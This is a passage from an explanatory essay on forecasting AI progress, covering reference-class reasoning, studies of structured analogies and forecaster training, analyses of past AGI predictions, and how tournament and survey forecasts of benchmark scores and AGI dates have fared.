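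The study included two measures of AI and found no jump of ten years or more in either. The ratings of chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend covered only two years. Two measures are too few to show that progress in AI is unusually smooth. Grace also noticed, though she had not checked thoroughly, that sharp changes in a trend's rate of progress usually coincided with jumps. A forecaster who sees a jump should therefore perhaps expect faster progress afterwards.

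### Who chooses the class?

Much of the outside view's reputation comes from experiments on everyday planning. *Inside outside view*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, describes students who expected to finish a task about ten days before the deadline. On average they finished one day before it, as they had with similar tasks in the past. The economist Robin Hanson concluded that people who forecast the distant future should also look for a class of similar cases, rather than trying to picture what will happen.

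Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that this leads to "reference class tennis". He showed how three people could classify an AI that improves itself:

- **A prophecy.** A LessWrong user compared it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had always been wrong. The forecast is that nothing much will happen.
- **A new kind of economy.** Hanson compared it with the rise of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth. He predicted an economy that doubles every week or two.
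- **A new kind of design process.** Yudkowsky himself would compare it with the origin of life and the start of human invention. The forecast is a change so great that anyone extending present trends will look far too cautious.

Whatever happens, one of the three will be able to say afterwards that the right reference class was obvious. Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for homework, where the new case is as similar to the past cases as they are to each other. He compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many drawn from it. The origin of farming and a self-improving AI are not similar in this way.

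Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single extrapolation. He thought the main question was how well tested each person's concepts were, and he asked what track record people had when they relied on concepts like "intelligence" and "self-improving". This is a fair challenge, because Yudkowsky offers no experiments showing that the approach he prefers, reasoning about causes and making only weak, vague predictions, works for distant technologies either.

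People had argued over the same problem in a 2005 mailing list thread called *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. One participant suggested creating a class for events that resemble nothing else by collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many came true. Another answered that if no class is immediately obvious, you can't make one up and call the result an outside view. The proposed count would produce a real frequency, but it would put a physicist's prediction of a chain reaction in the same class as a preacher's prediction of the end of the world.

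In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo objects mostly to the term itself. He had heard people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. The experiments support none of these, so he thinks that people who call them the outside view credit them with a reputation that belongs to reference classes. He recommends dropping the term and naming the method. One reviewer of the essay found the broad distinction useful and thought a permanent ban went too far.

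Kokotajlo approves of reference classes and cites Davidson's four as a proper example. But he also says that a reference class needs more cases and closer similarities than an analogy does, and by that standard Davidson's classes are doubtful. One contains perhaps two events, and the most informative has 11 successes from fields as different as medicine and transport. The classes are better than a single analogy but much closer to a collection of analogies than to the curriculum teams.

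### Weighting several classes

A forecaster who can't decide between classes doesn't have to pick one. Suppose that in 1956 someone gave equal weight to *f* = 1/50 and *f* = 1/300. The chance of 70 failures in a row was 41% on the first assumption and 81% on the second. Because the first made the failures more surprising, its weight falls from 50% to about 34%, and the second rises to 66%. The combined forecast for the next ten years is then:

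0.34 × 7.8% + 0.66 × 2.6% ≈ 4.4%

Davidson used this procedure for his final estimate. The forecaster still has to use judgement to choose the classes and their starting weights, but these choices are explicit, so a critic can change a weight and see how much the estimate changes.

The forecaster can then add direct evidence about present systems. Suppose someone thinks that the abilities of today's AI are ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in a world where it doesn't. Odds of 4.4 to 95.6 then become 44 to 95.6, a probability of about 31%. Someone who thinks those abilities are a tenth as likely in the first world would end up at about 0.5%.

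These ratios are invented, but they show that most of the disagreement can come from opinions about present systems. Switching between the two opinions changes the forecast by a factor of nearly seventy, while switching between the two classes changes it by a factor of three. In 2021 Davidson thought direct evidence should lower forecasts for the next few years, because the best systems were far less capable than AGI. Someone impressed by the progress since then could accept all his classes and weights and still conclude that the evidence should now raise those forecasts.

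## How accurate such forecasts have been

Tom Davidson gave an 8% chance that AGI would arrive by 2036, and it may take ten years to find out whether it does. Meanwhile, researchers have tested reasoning from past cases on questions with quicker answers, and the target dates of many shorter-range forecasts about AI have passed.

### What analogies add to expert judgement

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight real conflicts. In one, professional athletes threatened to strike for a larger share of revenue. In another, a country threatened to bomb its neighbour's new dam. The researchers disguised the conflicts that were already over and offered three to six possible outcomes for each. Random guesses would have been right 28% of the time.

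Some of the experts simply chose an outcome. Others first listed as many similar conflicts as they could, noted the likenesses and differences, and rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10. They also marked which of the possible outcomes was closest to how each earlier conflict had ended. The researchers then took as the forecast the outcome of whichever conflict the expert had rated most similar. Their working paper, Green and Armstrong's *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), gives these results:

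| Source of the forecast | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 28% |
| Experts without analogies | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 97 | 46% |
| Experts who thought of one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Experts who thought of two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Expertise alone did little to make forecasts accurate. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a companion study in which undergraduates were right 29% of the time. Structured analogies produced more accurate forecasts than unaided experts did for seven of the eight conflicts.

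Writers on AI usually argue from one analogy, but a single analogy helped little in this experiment. Experts who could think of only one were right 38% of the time, compared with 34% for those who looked for analogies and found none. Experts who thought of several did better, but that may be because they knew more about disputes. The researchers also did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and they tested only eight conflicts, which is a small sample.

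The experts often made poor use of their own analogies. In 22 cases, an expert's personal prediction contradicted the analogies they had just listed. These predictions were right 25% of the time, while the researchers' rule would have been right 45% of the time. Listing the cases first and deciding in advance how to use them therefore seems to help. Rodney Brooks did the opposite when he looked for an analogy to fit what he already believed about AI.

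We should be cautious about applying these results to technology. Strikes and takeovers are common, and many of the experts had lived through similar ones, but nobody has lived through the arrival of human-level AI. The experts also chose from a short list of outcomes that didn't specify timing, which is much of what AI forecasters disagree about.

### Do comparison classes improve forecasts?

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied a larger group of forecasters in a tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. A typical question was whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to a training course of less than an hour, which covered base rates and comparison classes, their term for reference classes.

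They measured accuracy with the Brier score, for which lower is better. On a yes-or-no question, if *p* is the probability a forecaster gave to the event, and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, then:

Brier score = 2(*p* − *o*)²

Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.18, where lower is better. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.5, and being certain and wrong gives 2. Trained forecasters scored between 6% and 12% better than untrained ones, depending on the year.

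In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. After the researchers adjusted for each question's difficulty, the average error was 0.17 for the 580 explanations that cited comparison classes, 0.42 for all explanations that cited any principle, and 0.49 for untrained forecasters.

This is encouraging for reference classes, but the forecasters chose when to use them, and probably did so mostly when good precedents were easy to find. Such averages can mislead. Explanations that cited another of the ten principles, reviewing past mistakes, scored 1.04, by far the worst result, presumably because people review their mistakes after making bad forecasts.

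The first year provides a fairer test, because the researchers randomly assigned people to two courses that year. A course on comparison classes and other ideas about probability improved scores by 10%. The other course, which taught people to imagine scenarios and question their assumptions, improved them by 11%. So a little training helps, but the experiment gives no strong reason to attribute the improvement to comparison classes in particular.

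In AI, the questions most like these are short-term ones with a history of results, such as how much the best score on a test will rise within a year. A forecaster can look up how quickly scores rose in the past, but there is no such history for human-level AI.

### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They reported that experts contradicted one another considerably, that the most common forecast was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, and that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's.

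The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake, as Katja Grace explained in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* The public data didn't record whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction. It marked 62 predictions as relying on "expert authority", meaning an expert's judgement without reasons, so experts who gave reasons ended up among the 33 supposed non-experts. Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were in both groups.

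Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error because he and Armstrong had published their data. Armstrong then compared four groups properly:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
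| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the samples are small. The difference doesn't show that AGI researchers know more, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. Their optimism may have come before their expertise.

According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts also revised the collection by removing duplicates, survey summaries and predictions that were not about general AI, and by adding some missing predictions. That left 65 predictions. The median date under Armstrong and Sotala's method stayed at 2030, while the mean moved from 2040 to 2046. In the revised data, the correlation between people's age and how long they expected to wait for AI was only −0.017. This contradicts a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time for their own old age, which would mean older people predict shorter waits.

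People who volunteer a prediction in public tend to name earlier dates than similar people who answer a survey, by roughly a decade according to AI Impacts. For example, all six pre-1980 predictions in the collection put AI less than thirty years away. But when the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI even by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala had counted his whole survey as one prediction. Herbert Simon's confidence was therefore less typical of computer scientists than histories that quote only the boldest forecasts suggest.

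A collection like this is also a weak test of accuracy because, until human-level AI exists, the only predictions that can be shown wrong are those that were too early. A 1970 prediction of AI by 1990 failed decades ago, but a prediction that it would arrive in 2200 can't yet be shown wrong, even if AI arrives next year. The failures so far would therefore all be overestimates of progress, even if forecasters were generally too sceptical. To compare overestimates and underestimates fairly, we need questions that are settled on a fixed date and can turn out either way.

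### Scores that rose faster than expected

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict scores on several AI tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best program then scored 6.9%. The forecasters' median prediction was about 13% for the middle of 2022 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress, but the best score passed 50% by the middle of 2022, three years earlier than they had forecast.

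On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, the forecasters expected 57% and the result was about 68%. This miss was smaller, but both results lay far out in the tails of the forecasts, which were therefore overconfident as well as too low. The forecasters did better on two tests of computer vision.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for the following year. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) that he and Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, did best and were both well calibrated. So people could forecast these scores reasonably well once they had seen how fast progress could be, though two tests are too few to show that the skill would last.

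The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI or on another danger, such as nuclear war. Others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. By the time the institute scored the first results, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

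| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters' median date for it had been 2035, and the experts' 2030.

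The superforecasters' errors on the four outcomes are better described as one large error about how fast language models would improve, because better language models raised all the scores together. Treating the outcomes as independent would exaggerate the mistake, since the superforecasters' figures would then imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen.

The same people were too hopeful about climate technology. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. Their error about AI therefore didn't come from a general tendency to underestimate technology.

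Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either a simple program that extended the current trend or one that assumed nothing would change. The institute explains that "no change" was hard to beat because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. It would have been a very inaccurate forecast for the AI tests. The median of people's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

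Forecasters continued to underestimate AI's scores on some tests. On one benchmark of hard programming problems, the median forecast was 14%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. We can't tell whether the forecasters were also overconfident without knowing the range around that median.

### The forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest surveyed 421 people on where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores their forecasts. Most participants had worked in or studied AI, though usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

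| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

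These forecasts were much more accurate than the ones from 2021 and 2022. The forecasters expected fast progress and had to look only one year ahead. Some answered after OpenAI announced its o3 system, which had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. The forecasters still underestimated the Cybench score by 20 percentage points, partly because they thought developers would not want to publicise a model that was good at hacking.

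SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the forecasters were too optimistic, and faulty problems may partly explain why. Epoch AI doubted this, because earlier analyses suggested that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reported, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that had never seen the expected solutions could hardly have scored much above 84%, so the forecast score of 88% was nearly impossible to reach.

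The survey's participants also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigned to its models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many had correctly argued that models would not invent truly new threats, but overlooked that a model could also reach the high level by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

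In forecasting AI's wider effects, the survey's respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern about technology. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, but even if that had tripled, the fastest growth that many of them assumed, revenue would have reached only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

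### Forecasts that ran ahead

*AI 2027*, a scenario about self-improving AI, appeared in April 2025. Early in 2026, its authors graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted. In a later grading, the figure was closer to 75%.

In the scenario, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 35 months and happen in March 2028. At 75%, it would take about 31 months and happen in November 2027. This calculation is crude, because the scenario's later stages depend on AI accelerating its own development. If that acceleration doesn't happen, the delay could be far longer.

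The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. Faulty problems in the benchmark may explain part of the gap.

The scenario was a detailed story about one possible future, and not all of its authors considered its dates the most likely. Epoch AI notes that one of them, Eli Lifland, at one point had a median date for AGI of around 2031. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says they were highly uncertain when they published the scenario and still are. That is a fair defence against the charge of overconfidence, but the graded predictions were still too fast. Even so, progress at 65% of an extremely fast pace may still be faster than most people expected, so the grading doesn't vindicate forecasters who thought progress was about to stop.

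Metaculus users forecast when a "weakly general AI" will exist, and their median date also moved later between 2025 and 2026. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on AGI showed it as 23 August 2028.

A forecaster can move a predicted date later without having made a mistake. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up should expect the same number of further rolls after each miss. Likewise, a forecaster can reasonably expect the same wait after a year without the event, which moves the median date one year later. Only a bigger shift would mean that the forecaster now believes progress is slower than they had thought.

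### Why both errors can happen together

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined the Metaculus forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. On these, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated other measures, including the power of the fastest supercomputers, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

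Some of these measures have little to do with what AI can do. Prieto points out that many of the fastest supercomputers run scientific simulations rather than train AI. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT had been out for long. Still, the combination makes sense, because developers can work directly on raising a test score, and a single new method can raise many scores within months. A wider effect also requires AI to be reliable outside the test, and people and organisations to change how they work.

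Forecasters who treat a test as a substitute for the real work can predict too late a date for the test and too early a date for the job. They assume that a machine able to pass the test could also do the job, so they expect it to be a long time before one passes. When a machine passes early, they expect machines to be able to do the job at once. Geoffrey Hinton made the second mistake in his advice about radiologists, since he treated reading scans as nearly the whole of their work.

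The two errors can also cancel out. Suppose that in 2022 someone expected AI to reach olympiad gold in 2035 and to change how most schools teach mathematics two years later, in 2037. AI reached gold-medal level in 2025. If the schools do change in 2037, the forecaster will have been right about that date despite placing the olympiad result ten years too late and underestimating by ten years how long schools would take to adapt. An accurate date is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understood how the change would happen.

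In the 2025 survey, however, forecasts of scores were mostly close, and revenue was among the largest underestimates, so people don't always underestimate scores and overestimate effects. Revenue can grow quickly while output per hour or public opinion hardly moves, which means a forecaster can underestimate one wider effect and overestimate another.

### How questions change the answers

The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply, and the 50% date was 2116.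 An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, but it was 69 years later. Perhaps people picture a list of separate problems when they read "task" and a whole working life when they read "occupation".

Other recent forecasts vary almost as much:

| Who answered | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a conversation test and several other tests, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
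| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "First general AI system": among other things, it passes a harder conversation test and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Digest survey, forecasts for 2025 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2030 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI is better than a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
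| Expert panel, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The two Metaculus dates are about four years apart because the second question has stricter criteria. The AI Digest's participants and the AI researchers answered a question with the same definition, yet their medians differ by 17 years. The surveys were little more than a year apart, so much of the difference probably comes from who answered. The AI Digest found its participants mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and readers who follow AI that closely may give earlier dates than other people would.

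The 2026 figures for experts and superforecasters come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked its panel in April and May for the chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. The date of 2050 applies only if that happens, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates their view. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century and half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall probability by 2050 is only 40%. (Medians of different people's answers don't combine exactly, so this is approximate.)

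An earlier question to the same panel caused more confusion. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would compress years of research into days and outdo any human software engineer. A reader objected that the experts had not said this. The question had asked what share of the panel would eventually judge that the rapid scenario fitted best. An expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose it would answer 23%, while thinking it very unlikely that a majority would. An expert who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it would give the same answer.

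In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute also writes that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Whether this should bring the 2050 date forward depends on why an expert chose it. Some people expect a long wait because they think test scores will rise slowly, and they should now expect AGI sooner. Others expected high scores all along but doubt that these are good evidence about real work. Epoch AI gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for a wait of several decades, as an example of someone who may hold this second view.

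A good short-term record also does not show whose long-term forecasts to believe. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass workers at every task by 2030 predicted the test scores about as well as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the questions that had come due and beliefs about the risk of human extinction by 2100. More of that tournament's questions will come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.
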